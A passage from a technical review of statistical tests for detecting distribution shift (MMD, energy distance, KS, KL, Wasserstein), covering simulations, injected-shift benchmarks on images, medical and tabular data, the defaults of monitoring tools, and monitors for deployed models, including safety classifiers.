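At 500 variables, all four shifts start from a small group of variables, and the neural test can search for projections that use few variables. A mean shift of the same length, spread evenly over 500 independent variables, would be much harder for it to detect. The test would have to find the direction from half of the data, 125 records per sample. The difference between the two sample means would have an average squared length of about 8.4, of which the shift contributes 0.4. Projecting on that difference keeps about a fifth of the shift's length, and a rough calculation gives the neural test a power of 20 per cent,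 compared with 50 per cent from the formula for MMD.

The same noise explains why the projected test loses power so quickly. With 500 variables and 250 records per sample, some direction separates the sample means by about 2 standard deviations by chance, so a real shift of 0.64 hardly changes the result of the search. With 60 variables, the chance gap is only 0.7.

In the "joint only" case, MMD has another difficulty. The number of records in each cluster varies by about 8 from sample to sample, and because the clusters are far apart when there are many variables, this variation probably changes MMD much more than the new correlations do.

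MMD did much better than the energy distance at 60 variables, for example 96 per cent against 51 for the variance shift, and the reason is less clear. In theory, the two have the same power when there are many variables and MMD uses the median bandwidth. The definition of the kernel may be one reason for the gap. Leaving out the factor 2 in the Gaussian exponent is equivalent to halving sigma^2, which roughly doubles the signal from a covariance change relative to the noise.

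*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* compares the sliced test with the projected test and with MMD tests using linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels. Each power estimate comes from 150 repetitions, so it can be off by up to 8 percentage points. When two of 60 variables had their variance raised to 7.29, the projected test had the highest power, and the sliced test did about as well as the Gaussian and Laplace MMD tests.

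A second experiment compared points on the surface of a five-dimensional sphere with points throughout the ball inside it. The Laplace kernel performed best, and the sliced test did much better than the Gaussian MMD and the projected test. This shift is also easy to see from the points' distances to the center, which are all 1 on the sphere and almost all less than 1 in the ball.

The paper concludes from these results, and from one with images of digits, that the sliced test works consistently well without tuning, whereas kernel tests depend on the choice of kernel. The comparison leaves out methods such as MMDAgg, which are designed to remove that dependence. The sliced test was also less powerful than all three MMD tests against a Gaussian mean shift, though using more directions raised its power and took more computing time.

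### The findings by type of shift

The studies mostly agree on mean shifts. MMD and the energy distance have nearly identical power, as theory predicts, and they do well when the shift could be in any direction. The neural test beats them in Hu and Lin's simulation because the shift there is almost entirely in one variable. The sliced distance does worse because averaging over random directions dilutes a shift that lies along a single direction.

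EMD was the most sensitive of the three distances to differences in variance in Tan and colleagues' simulation, but it was near the bottom of Stolte and colleagues' ranking for variance. The ranking reflects the missing results for unequal samples, so it does not contradict the simulation.

MMD barely detected a variance of 1.05 in each of 100 variables but was competitive in the sliced-distance experiment with 60 variables, where the shift was much larger. That experiment raised two variances to 7.29, which gives a KL(Q||P) of 4.3, about 70 times that of the smaller shift. In Hu and Lin's results, however, MMD misses even a single variance of 7.4 once there are a few hundred other variables.

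Results are most consistent for changes in correlation. The nearest-neighbour KL estimate performed best in Tan and colleagues' simulation, and neighbour-graph tests did in Stolte and colleagues' comparison. Both methods rely on the shortest distances between records, which change when correlations change, even though the average squared distance stays the same.

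## Shifts injected into real data

Researchers can evaluate a test on real data, and still know the right answer, by injecting a shift. They alter a known share of real images or records by a known amount and count how often the test detects a shift. The data keep the skewed columns, clusters and duplicates that most simulations leave out.

The size of a shift depends on the share of records altered as well as on the alteration itself. Suppose a share δ of the current records comes from an altered distribution R and the rest from P, so that Q = (1 - δ)P + δR. For any score f, the difference in average between P and Q is δ times the difference between P and R, so EMD(P, Q) = δ EMD(P, R). MMD is also multiplied by δ, and MMD^2 by δ^2. KL(P||Q) cannot exceed -log(1 - δ), because q is never below (1 - δ)p. If the lender's data pipeline corrupts 10 per cent of this week's applications, KL(P||Q)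 is at most 0.105, however much the corrupted records differ from the rest.

Altering 10 per cent of the records instead of all of them should raise the sample size needed to detect the shift about a hundredfold, because the noise in the MMD^2 estimate falls as 1/n.

### Altered digits and photographs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) set the pattern that later studies follow. It used two collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixel values per image) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 3,072 values per image).

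1. Divide the images at random into training, validation and test sets. The validation images are the reference sample and the test images the current one.
2. Alter 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the test images in one of ten ways.
3. Reduce every image to a short list of numbers, using a method fitted to the training images.
4. Test for a difference at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, with between 10 and 10,000 test images.
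5. Repeat with five random divisions.

They ran two tests on each list of numbers: MMD with a permutation threshold, and a KS test on each number separately with a Bonferroni correction. They used MMD on at most 1,000 test images because it needs a lot of computation. The table gives the detection rate in per cent, averaged over all the alterations.

| What the tests compare | Numbers per image | KS, 100 images | MMD, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
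|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 36 | 28 | 54 | 55 |
| Principal components | 32 | 36 | 38 | 54 | 55 |
| Random projections | 32 | 27 | 31 | 55 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33 | 43 | 56 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | 38 | 38 | 55 | 59 |
| Classifier's class probabilities | 10 | 47 | 35 | 70 | 50 |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The untrained one has random weights, so it compresses images in a random, nonlinear way. The classifier is a network trained to recognise the ten classes, the model a user would already have deployed.

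With 1,000 test images, the KS test's rate is 20 points higher than MMD's on the classifier's probabilities and 5 points lower on the untrained autoencoder. The next table compares the two best combinations, KS on the probabilities and MMD on the autoencoder, at the same sample size. Each rate comes from 30 runs, so differences of 10 points or less mean little.

| Alteration | KS on class probabilities | MMD on untrained autoencoder |
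|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, standard deviation 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixel noise, standard deviation 10 | 23 | 30 |
| Pixel noise, standard deviation 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Small rotation, displacement and zoom | 70 | 63 |
| Medium | 90 | 70 |
| Large | 97 | 87 |
| Adversarial changes | 83 | 40 |
| Images of one class removed | 40 | 30 |
| Medium distortion and class removal | 100 | 87 |
| Only one class left, with medium distortion | 100 | 100 |

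An adversarial change is a tiny alteration of the pixels, computed to make the classifier fail. It changes the class probabilities a lot but the image very little, so the largest gap in the table is unsurprising.

The class-removal row shows how much these averages depend on the mix of settings tested. With 10,000 images in each sample, a KS test corrected for ten outputs detects a gap of about 0.025 or more between two cumulative distribution functions. Removing a whole class lowers its share of the data by 10 percentage points, removing half of it by about 5, and removing a tenth by about 1. The classifier's probability for that class is near 1 for its members and near 0 for other images, so its distribution should shift by about the same amounts. The test should therefore detect two of the three settings, and its detection rate at that sample size was 70 per cent.

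Altering a smaller share of the images increased the number MMD needed, but by less than the hundredfold increase expected from the rule. When the researchers altered all the images, MMD detected 44 per cent of the alterations with 50 images. When they altered only 10 per cent, it needed 1,000 images, or 20 times as many, to reach the same rate. One likely reason is that the share did not limit every alteration. For example, when they kept only one class, this affected all the test images, and only the distortion was limited to 10 per cent of them.

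*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the benchmark at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Its rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, which is good agreement for so few runs. It also reported the two image collections separately. On raw pixels with 1,000 images, every test detected all the combined distortion-and-class shifts in MNIST but only about 60 per cent of them in CIFAR-10. On adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, MMD detected 7 per cent and the KS tests none.

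### How reducing dimension changes the winner

Reducing the number of variables makes a test much more powerful if the reduction preserves the shift, as the power formula for mean shifts shows, but no test on the reduced data can detect a shift that the reduction discards.

The KS test probably does better than MMD on class probabilities, though not elsewhere, because it uses only the order of the values. A confident classifier gives most images one probability near 1 and nine near 0. Blurring or rotating an image might move one of the small probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001. That can change its rank a lot, but the distance is tiny compared with the gap of about 1.4 between confident predictions for different classes, and the median heuristic sets MMD's bandwidth by gaps of that size. In principle, KL has the same advantage as the KS test, because rescaling a variable leaves KL unchanged,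 while EMD has the same weakness as MMD.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) found the same pattern on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compared tests on the classifier's probabilities with tests on its embedding, the list of internal features from which it computes them. For a standard network (ResNet50) and windows of 100 images, the AUROC on probabilities was 89 per cent for KS and 73 for MMD. On embeddings it was 75 for KS and 83 for MMD. With 1,000 images, KS on probabilities reached 100 per cent, while the other three combinations stayed between 83 and 86. Part of the gap between KS on probabilities and MMD arose because MMD had only 1,000 reference images and KS had 49,000. With windows of 100, the smaller reference sample makes little difference to MMD.

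The bandwidth may also have reduced MMD's power. Rabanser and colleagues give the kernel as exp(-|x-y|^2 / σ) and set σ to the median distance, whereas the usual heuristic divides the squared distance by twice the square of the median. For two records at the median distance M, the published kernel equals exp(-M), against 0.61 under the usual heuristic. If M is 10, the published kernel equals 0.00005 and its bandwidth is less than a quarter of the median distance. Power collapsed in that range in Yang's simulations. Vectors of class probabilities are at most 1.4 apart, so the published kernel does little harm there. If the software follows the published formula, part of the gain from compressing images before MMD comes from correcting the bandwidth. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give an equivalent formula.

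In medical images, the choice of features determines which shifts a test can find. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled real X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, without altering any pixels, to change the share of patients with a disease, the share of women, or the mix of scanners. They ran KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs, and MMD on 32 principal components of features from a separate network.

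- When the share of patients with a disease changed, the tests on outputs did best, and MMD on features detected fewer than half of the shifts on average.
- When the share of women in chest X-rays changed, the tests on outputs raised alarms less than 5 per cent of the time, no more than chance. MMD detected 85 per cent of these shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000, provided the feature network had learned from images without labels.
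- When the scanners changed in the mammograms, the tests on outputs found 25 per cent of the shifts with 250 examinations, and MMD on features from any trained network found at least 80 per cent.

Tests on features from networks trained to classify were much worse at detecting the change in the share of women, presumably because such training discards information that doesn't help predict the labels. With 1,000 images, running both kinds of test with a Bonferroni correction detected nearly every shift more than 80 per cent of the time. Each mammography examination has four images, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole examinations in the permutation test.

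The tests rank differently in other medical benchmarks. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in retinal images. According to Roschewitz and colleagues' summary, MMD-based tests were less accurate than tests on model outputs or a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart.

For text, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) similarly applies a KS test to the safety classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings, since the embeddings can shift while the distribution of the scores stays the same.

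The lender faces the same choice. It could compare only the default risks that its model predicts for the two sets of applicants. This would reduce a hundred variables to one and reveal a shift towards riskier applicants, but it would miss a change in debts and incomes that did not affect the predicted risks.

EMD and KL should benefit even more than MMD from dimension reduction, because their sampling errors depend so strongly on d, but none of these image studies included either distance.

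### KL and injected drift in tables

Recent benchmarks on tabular data include KL, but apply it to only one column at a time. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), on credit-risk monitoring, simulated a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in one variable. PSI detected it 32 per cent of the time with 200 records per sample and 96 per cent with 1,000. Binned KL had nearly the same power as PSI in large samples. A plain comparison of the two means would detect this shift about 70 per cent of the time with 200 records, so binning loses considerable power in small samples.

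Pullu and colleagues applied KL, PSI and other single-column measures to 20 artificial data streams in which only the relation between the variables and the outcome changes. The measures detected nothing in four of the five families of streams, and detected drift in the fifth only because of a fault in the program that generated the data. MMD and the sliced distance, applied to records that included the outcome as an extra column, detected the drift in all five. Single-column KL cannot detect a change in dependence alone. A KL estimate over the whole record might have done better, but Pullu and colleagues did not try one.

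The ranking reverses when the drift is in a single column. The daily-monitoring study *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* injected drift into single variables, and the KS test detected it on up to 90 per cent of days, while MMD with a default kernel detected almost nothing. MMD averages over all columns, so it can easily miss a change in one of them. MMD also had very few false alarms, so its threshold may have been stricter than intended.

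### A table with 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues' main experiment used a table that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. They kept the ten of its 158 numeric columns that were not constant and added a yes-or-no outcome constructed from the existing columns. The shift is a change in the rule that sets this outcome. Under the old rule, the outcome is yes if a collection of products has any visual similarity to the item it was built around, which is true of 22 per cent of rows. Under the new rule, the similarity has to be in the text, which is true of 45 per cent. The two rules give different outcomes for 57 per cent of rows.

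To inject drift, they used the new rule to set the outcome in some rows and left the ten real columns unchanged. At full strength, the new rule applied to 45 per cent of rows under strong drift and 2.5 per cent under weak drift. They split the rows into 50 consecutive buckets of about 2.75 million, started the drift after about 29 buckets, and compared each bucket with 100,000 reference rows. The table gives the results for strong drift as percentages of buckets.

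| Drift over time | MMD, detected | MMD, false alarms | Sliced distance, detected | Sliced distance, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 95 | 3 | 95 | 10 |
| Gradual | 71 | 3 | 76 | 7 |
| Incremental | 71 | 3 | 76 | 10 |
| Recurring | 83 | 3 | 83 | 13 |

The MMD test used random Fourier features, which make it fast enough for buckets of this size, taking 2.7 seconds per bucket. On average it detected 80.4 per cent of the drifting buckets, with a false alarm rate of 3.2 per cent. The sliced Wasserstein distance detected 82.7 per cent, with a false alarm rate of about 10 per cent.

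The thresholds account for much of this difference. Pullu and colleagues set the MMD threshold at 0.003, just above the 99th percentile of the statistic in 29 buckets from before the drift. The false-alarm rate includes those same buckets, so it is partly measured on the data used to set the threshold. For the sliced distance, they used a fixed threshold of 0.05 without checking it against data that had not drifted. The same threshold raised alarms in 50 to 100 per cent of their image comparisons with no shift.

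A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent means one false alarm per scenario, almost certainly in bucket 25, where the MMD statistic was about 20 times its usual pre-drift level. The collections in that bucket were 19 per cent larger than in the reference data and their similarity scores were 11 to 13 per cent lower, so MMD had detected a real difference that was already in the data.

The KS test on each column raised an alarm in every bucket, with or without drift. Two columns contained identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. The test compared the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, not random samples, so the identification numbers differed by a KS statistic of about 0.20 in every bucket. At these sample sizes, any gap above roughly 0.02 was enough for an alarm. The drifting outcome differed by about 0.06, which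 is also above that threshold, so the KS test might have detected the strong drift if the identification numbers had been left out. Pullu and colleagues did not run that comparison.

The exact MMD test with shuffling also raised alarms in 98 per cent of the buckets without drift. The non-random choice of rows is a more likely cause than the small differences in bandwidth between buckets that Pullu and colleagues suspect, because a permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at any bandwidth chosen without using the sample labels. The random-features version avoided the problem because its threshold came from earlier buckets, which differed from the reference rows in the same way.

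### Why weak drift went undetected

In the weak scenarios, between 0.29 and 0.57 per cent of all outcomes changed, where the total includes the buckets before the drift. MMD detected none of the drifting buckets. The sliced distance flagged 10 to 17 per cent of them, about the same share as without drift.

The mixture formula explains this. The new rule applied to 2.5 per cent of rows instead of 45 per cent, so the sliced distance caused by the drift is 18 times smaller and MMD^2 is 324 times smaller. Even if strong drift had produced an MMD^2 of 0.01, more than three times the threshold, weak drift would add only 0.00003 to a statistic that averaged about 0.0002 before any drift began.

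More rows would not help much. At full strength, the weak drift raises the share of yes outcomes from 21.9 to 22.5 per cent. The standard error of that difference is about 0.13 points at these sample sizes, so counting the outcomes would already give a gap of four standard errors. But in bucket 25 the share was 19.1 per cent without any injected drift, so a monitor sensitive enough to detect the weak drift would also react to natural variation several times as large. Pullu and colleagues tried only two drift strengths, with one run each, so their results do not show where between the two strengths detection begins.

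The experiment also provides little evidence about shifts in the inputs, because the inputs stayed the same. All the injected drift was in an invented outcome included in the tested data. The lender could not run such a test on this week's applications, because it will not know for many months who defaults.

### What an injected shift cannot show

An injection study needs a comparison that contains no shift, and real data do not always provide one. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of MNIST differ even before any shift is injected. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. They avoided this problem in their main experiment by splitting the data at random, but time-ordered data such as Trendyol's can't be split that way.

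A test can also have a high detection rate for shifts that don't matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier computes its outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal features, so the features can move in more than 1,000 directions without changing any output. Badea and colleagues moved the features in one of these directions. MMD on 64 principal components of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while MMD on the outputs never did, and the classifiers' errors hardly changed.

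They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. With 200 images per sample, MMD on features detected 97 per cent of these changes and MMD on outputs 52 per cent. Yet the feature-based signals predicted the rise in the classifiers' main error measure no better than a constant guess, while three signals based on outputs or predicted errors beat that guess. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found a similarly weak link between distance and loss of accuracy for programs that recognise AI-written text. It measured KL and W2 between embeddings of texts from different language models, and only one of the four rank correlations with the loss of accuracy, for KL, was statistically significant.

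The test that best detects injected shifts may not be the best at detecting shifts that occur in practice. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, added noise to hospital records and swapped some of the variables to choose a detector for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They chose MMD on the model's outputs, although that combination was among the weakest on Rabanser and colleagues' images. On unaltered records, it raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two other hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The upgrade may not have changed the model's outputs, or the detector may have missed the change. It is hard to tell which, because a shift that was not injected has no known answer to check against.

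When the true shifts are unknown, some researchers judge a test by a practical outcome. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used MMD to decide when to retrain malware classifiers, then measured their accuracy. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as those retrained at regular intervals, with far fewer retrainings.

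## Monitoring deployed models

Owners of deployed models usually rely on monitoring software, which compares new data with a reference sample every day or week and sends an alert when a statistic crosses a limit. Most of this software checks one column at a time and uses a fixed limit rather than a permutation threshold.

### What the tools compute by default

Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* gives the defaults of a widely used open-source library, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives those of a large cloud platform. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* shows an example configuration for Amazon's service. One of the detectors in DataEval, another open-source library, uses the Wasserstein distance.

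| Tool | What it computes for a numerical column | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 records | Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | p-value of 0.05 |
| Evidently AI, more than 1,000 records | Wasserstein distance, normalised | 0.1 |
| Google Cloud | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.3 |
| AWS | A comparison of the column's distribution with a baseline | 0.1 |
| DataEval, Wasserstein detector | Distance from training to current data, divided by distance from training to validation data | 1.4 |

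Evidently's library reports drift for a whole table only when at least half of its columns drift. Users can switch to the population stability index (PSI, the symmetric KL of binned data), KL or the energy distance, each with a default limit of 0.1. The library also offers MMD but applies it to one column at a time, so it cannot detect a change in the correlations between columns.

Other platforms offer similar choices. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the Jensen–Shannon distance, PSI, a normalised Wasserstein distance and the KS test for input drift. DataRobot shows only PSI in its interface, but programmers can request KL and several related measures. IBM computes a Jensen–Shannon distance for each column. Some tools can also test all columns jointly, and DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes some detectors that do this.

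Vendors disagree about which distance to use. Domino Data Lab's archived manual, *Monitoring data drift*, marks the Wasserstein distance, the energy distance and the KS statistic "DO NOT USE". NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* recommends Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon for continuous columns, but warns that Wasserstein reacts strongly to outliers.

### Why a fixed limit is not a test

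A test fixes the false-alarm rate and lets the threshold follow from the sample size. A fixed limit on a distance does the reverse.

When a Gaussian column has not shifted, its estimated Wasserstein distance averages about 1.8/√n standard deviations, which is 0.058 with 1,000 records per sample and 0.026 with 5,000. With 1,000 records, the distance exceeds a limit of 0.1 by chance at least 2.5 per cent of the time. With the lender's 5,000 it practically never does, and a 5 per cent test would use a limit of about 0.045. With the limit at 0.1, all 100 of the lender's columns could shift by 0.04 standard deviations, or two standard errors, usually without raising an alert. MMD would usually detect a shift a third as large.

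A limit of 0.3 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence is far looser. For a Gaussian column, it corresponds to a mean shift of about 1.4 standard deviations with base-2 logarithms and a larger one with natural logarithms. Average income among the lender's applicants would have to move by about 70 standard errors to exceed the limit.

Dividing by a baseline, as the Wasserstein detector in DataEval does, adjusts for sample size but not for the random variation in the two distances. If the training, validation and current samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, the ratio averages a little above 1 but varies a lot. By a rough calculation, it exceeds 1.4 in about one column in five. The detector declares drift when any column's ratio exceeds the limit, so with 100 columns it would nearly always raise a false alarm.

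In a NannyML experiment with a reference sample of 5,000 and no shift, the Jensen–Shannon distance fell steadily as the current sample grew from 100 to 3,000 records. In another, where a category's share rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the distance stayed the same at every sample size. Sampling error matters much more when the shift is small than when it is that large.

Fixed limits on distance are useful because, with millions of rows, a test raises alarms for differences too small to matter. Seldon's *Drift Detection* makes the case for p-values, which separate drift from natural randomness but do not measure the size of the drift. A monitor can require both a low p-value and a distance large enough to matter.

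The choice of reference sample also affects which shifts a test detects. Microsoft's ready-made configuration uses recent production data as the reference. Suppose the lender compares each week with the week before, and average debt rises by 0.01 standard deviations a week. No weekly comparison comes near a limit of 0.1, though average debt rises by about half a standard deviation in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed sample from the training period would reveal the change after about ten weeks, but it would also flag any seasonal pattern missing from that period.

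### Thirty days of daily checks

Even a valid test produces false alarms when repeated. A daily test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 79 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, and raises 1.5 on average. Testing 14 independent columns at 5 per cent each gives at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* counts false alarms on Adult Income, a public dataset of census records with 14 columns. The experiment draws a random batch from the dataset on each of 30 days, so there is no drift to detect. It is repeated with five random seeds. PSI uses ten bins and a limit of 0.2, and MMD uses 100 shuffles. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm.

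| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a large reference sample and ten well-filled bins, PSI exceeds 0.2 by chance about 35 per cent of the time at 50 records and 2 per cent at 100. If one column out of 14 is enough for an alarm, there would be an alarm almost every day at 50 records, as in the table, but on only about 7 days in 30 at 100 records, where the experiment had 29. Several of the 14 columns have rare categories or many records with the same value, so some bins are probably almost empty, which can add large terms to PSI. The study's advice to use PSI only above about 200 records therefore depends on the data as well as on the 0.2 limit.

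The KS and MMD counts are suspiciously low, since a correct 5 per cent test should flag 1.5 days on average. The study reports results with a Bonferroni correction for the 14 columns, and they equal the uncorrected results in every cell, although the text describes a large reduction from the correction. The simplest explanation is that the software had already applied a correction to both sets of results.

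In the study's second experiment, the KS test detected drift in a single column and MMD did not. The age column drifted upwards by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days. With 200 records a day, the KS test raised an alarm on 30 per cent of the drifting days for the 5-year shift and PSI on 40 per cent, while MMD missed the 20-year shift on every day.

The units of the columns are a more likely cause of MMD's poor result than its default kernel settings, the explanation given in the study. The study doesn't mention standardising the columns, and one of the 14 is a census weight with a standard deviation of about 100,000. Under the median heuristic, sigma would be of the same order, and the squared distance between two typical records would be around 10^10, while making someone 20 years older would change that distance by only about 400.

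The same test should have worked with standardised columns. The five-year shift in age is about 0.37 standard deviations in these data. For a shift of that size, the power formula for mean shifts, adjusted for the study's reference sample of 2,000, gives roughly 90 per cent power with 200 records, even though only one of the 14 columns shifts. Rerunning the experiment with standardised columns would test this inference.

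### Scores and embeddings of a safety classifier

A safety classifier assigns each prompt sent to a language model a probability of being harmful. Its operator rarely learns quickly whether those probabilities were right. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests monitors for four such classifiers, two small and two with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

Each simulated stream starts with 500 harmless prompts and continues with 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The main monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference after every prompt, using the KS statistic. Hundreds of overlapping checks would make an ordinary 5 per cent threshold useless. The monitor sets its threshold another way:

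1. Run the monitor on 50 streams without a shift.
2. Record the largest KS statistic that each stream produces.
3. Use the 97th percentile of these maxima as the threshold.

The resulting false-alarm rate should be about 3 per cent for a whole stream, not for a single check. On control streams it ranged from 2.0 to 9.5 per cent across the four classifiers, which is not surprising because the 97th percentile was estimated from 50 values.

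All 800 streams with a shift eventually triggered an alarm. In 694 of them, the alarm came after the shift and the matching control stream triggered none. The average delay was about 40 prompts with the shorter window. These shifts are easy to detect because most of the new prompts are harmful and all the reference prompts are harmless. The experiment measures how fast a monitor detects a change in the mix of prompts, not loss of accuracy.

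MMD on the classifiers' embeddings detected the shift in all 120 streams where the study tried it, exactly 100 prompts after the change. This was the smallest delay the MMD program could record, because it only examined windows that lay entirely after the change. The KS monitor could raise an alarm while its window still held both old and new prompts, so its shorter delays don't show that it detects shifts faster than MMD.

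The false-alarm rates are not comparable either. The MMD rates were 0 to 10 per cent of 30 windows per classifier, each checked once, while the KS rates cover whole streams. A window with 30 per cent new prompts would have only 9 per cent of the full MMD^2, so a fair comparison would need to include such windows.

Harmless traffic can also vary. The study mixed prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, and removed those that one classifier scored as harmful. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate for that classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6 per cent. An operator who calibrates a monitor on tidy test data should therefore expect many alarms in the first week of real use.

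An alternative to calibration is a test that stays valid however long it runs. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new score s, multiplying its wealth by 1 + λ(s - μ), where μ is the average score without a shift and λ is a stake chosen before the score arrives. If there is no shift, the expected wealth stays at 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

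The guarantee requires the true μ. In simulations, estimating μ from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from under 1 per cent to between 1.0 and 4.5 per cent over 500 prompts. The betting test was also slower than the KS monitor, with an average delay of 35.7 prompts compared with 27.5 when both had the same 500 reference scores.

Weak shifts take longer to find. In a simulation with one classifier, the KS monitor detected the change 80 per cent of the time once new prompts made up 20 per cent of the traffic. A CUSUM monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4 per cent, after about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave rates of about 100 per cent and 6.6 per cent.

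After an alarm, the system tries to correct the classifier's output by estimating the density ratio between old and new prompts. It trains a logistic regression on the embeddings, much as a classifier-based KL estimate does. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two sets perfectly, which made the ratios useless. Such a separation is little evidence of a shift. In a control with no shift, using sets of 300 and 200 embeddings of 768 numbers each, the regression reached 94 per cent accuracy on its training data but performed at chance on new data. Compressing the embeddings to 32 principal components made the ratios usable for the two large classifiers, on the one type of shift where the study measured this.

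### A year of real network traffic

Experimenters created all of these shifts. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) studied a year of encrypted traffic recorded on an internet provider's main lines. A classifier trained on the first week identifies which of more than a hundred services each connection belongs to, using features such as the sizes and directions of its first packets.

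Their detector computes a normalised Wasserstein distance for each feature between a reference window and the current one, then averages the distances, weighting each feature by its importance to the classifier. They also tried MMD with various kernels and sensitivity levels, found no benefit for their task and left it out, but they give no figures for MMD. They add that MMD would make it harder to tell which feature had drifted.

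The largest drift came in March, when the detector's output peaked and the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision with the share of each class it finds) fell sharply. Soukup and colleagues attribute it to a change in the infrastructure that recorded the traffic. The drift affected most services at once, although nothing suggests that users changed their behaviour. A lender could see similar drift after a software update that codes missing incomes as zero.

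Without retraining, the F1 score averaged 0.55 over the year. Retraining at each alarm raised it to 0.86, with 33 alarms over the year. Soukup and colleagues did not compare this with 33 retrainings at regular intervals, so part of the gain may come from retraining itself rather than from its timing. Weighting the features by importance made almost no difference to the F1 score, but without retraining it cut the number of alarms from 335 to 191.

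The distance and the F1 score did not always move together. The distance rose every weekend, sometimes almost to the limit, with no significant effect on the classifier. Between May and July, and at several other times, the retrained classifier's F1 score declined between alarms while the distance changed little.

### Whether a detected shift predicts worse performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat data shift and loss of performance as separate questions with separate tests. The null hypothesis for data shift is that the data have the same distribution as before. For performance, it is that performance has fallen by no more than a margin τ, which the user sets according to what matters clinically. They cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered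 with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for monitoring after deployment.

In this scheme, an alarm from the shift test triggers the performance test, which needs correct labels. Doctors therefore need to check cases only after an alarm. But if the shift test misses a change, nobody measures the damage to the model's performance. This is likely to happen with a change in correlations if the shift test has little power against it.

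Performance can also be monitored without labels, at least in part. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that measures how much slightly different versions of a model disagree about the new data.

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so that one can draw many versions of the model.
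2. Draw a set of records from held-out data without a shift. Find the share of records on which each version's prediction differs from the average model's, and keep the largest share.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn how large this number gets by chance.
4. Compute the same number on the current data, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the chosen percentile of the values from step 3.

Model versions disagree more when a shift moves records into a region where the model is uncertain, but not when the shift is among records that every version classifies alike, however large the MMD or EMD.

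Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three data shifts known to make a model worse: heart patients from different hospitals, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue images from different hospitals. MMD used a kernel learned by a neural network. Detectron, an earlier method, retrains copies of the model to disagree on the new data. The table gives detection rates (%) for 10, 20 and 50 current records at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate.

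| | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, learned kernel | 9, 12, 27 | 24, 10, 5 | 42, 62, 69 |
| Test on the model's outputs | 13, 22, 46 | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 |
| Detectron | 24, 57, 82 | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
| D3M | 38, 25, 69 | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |

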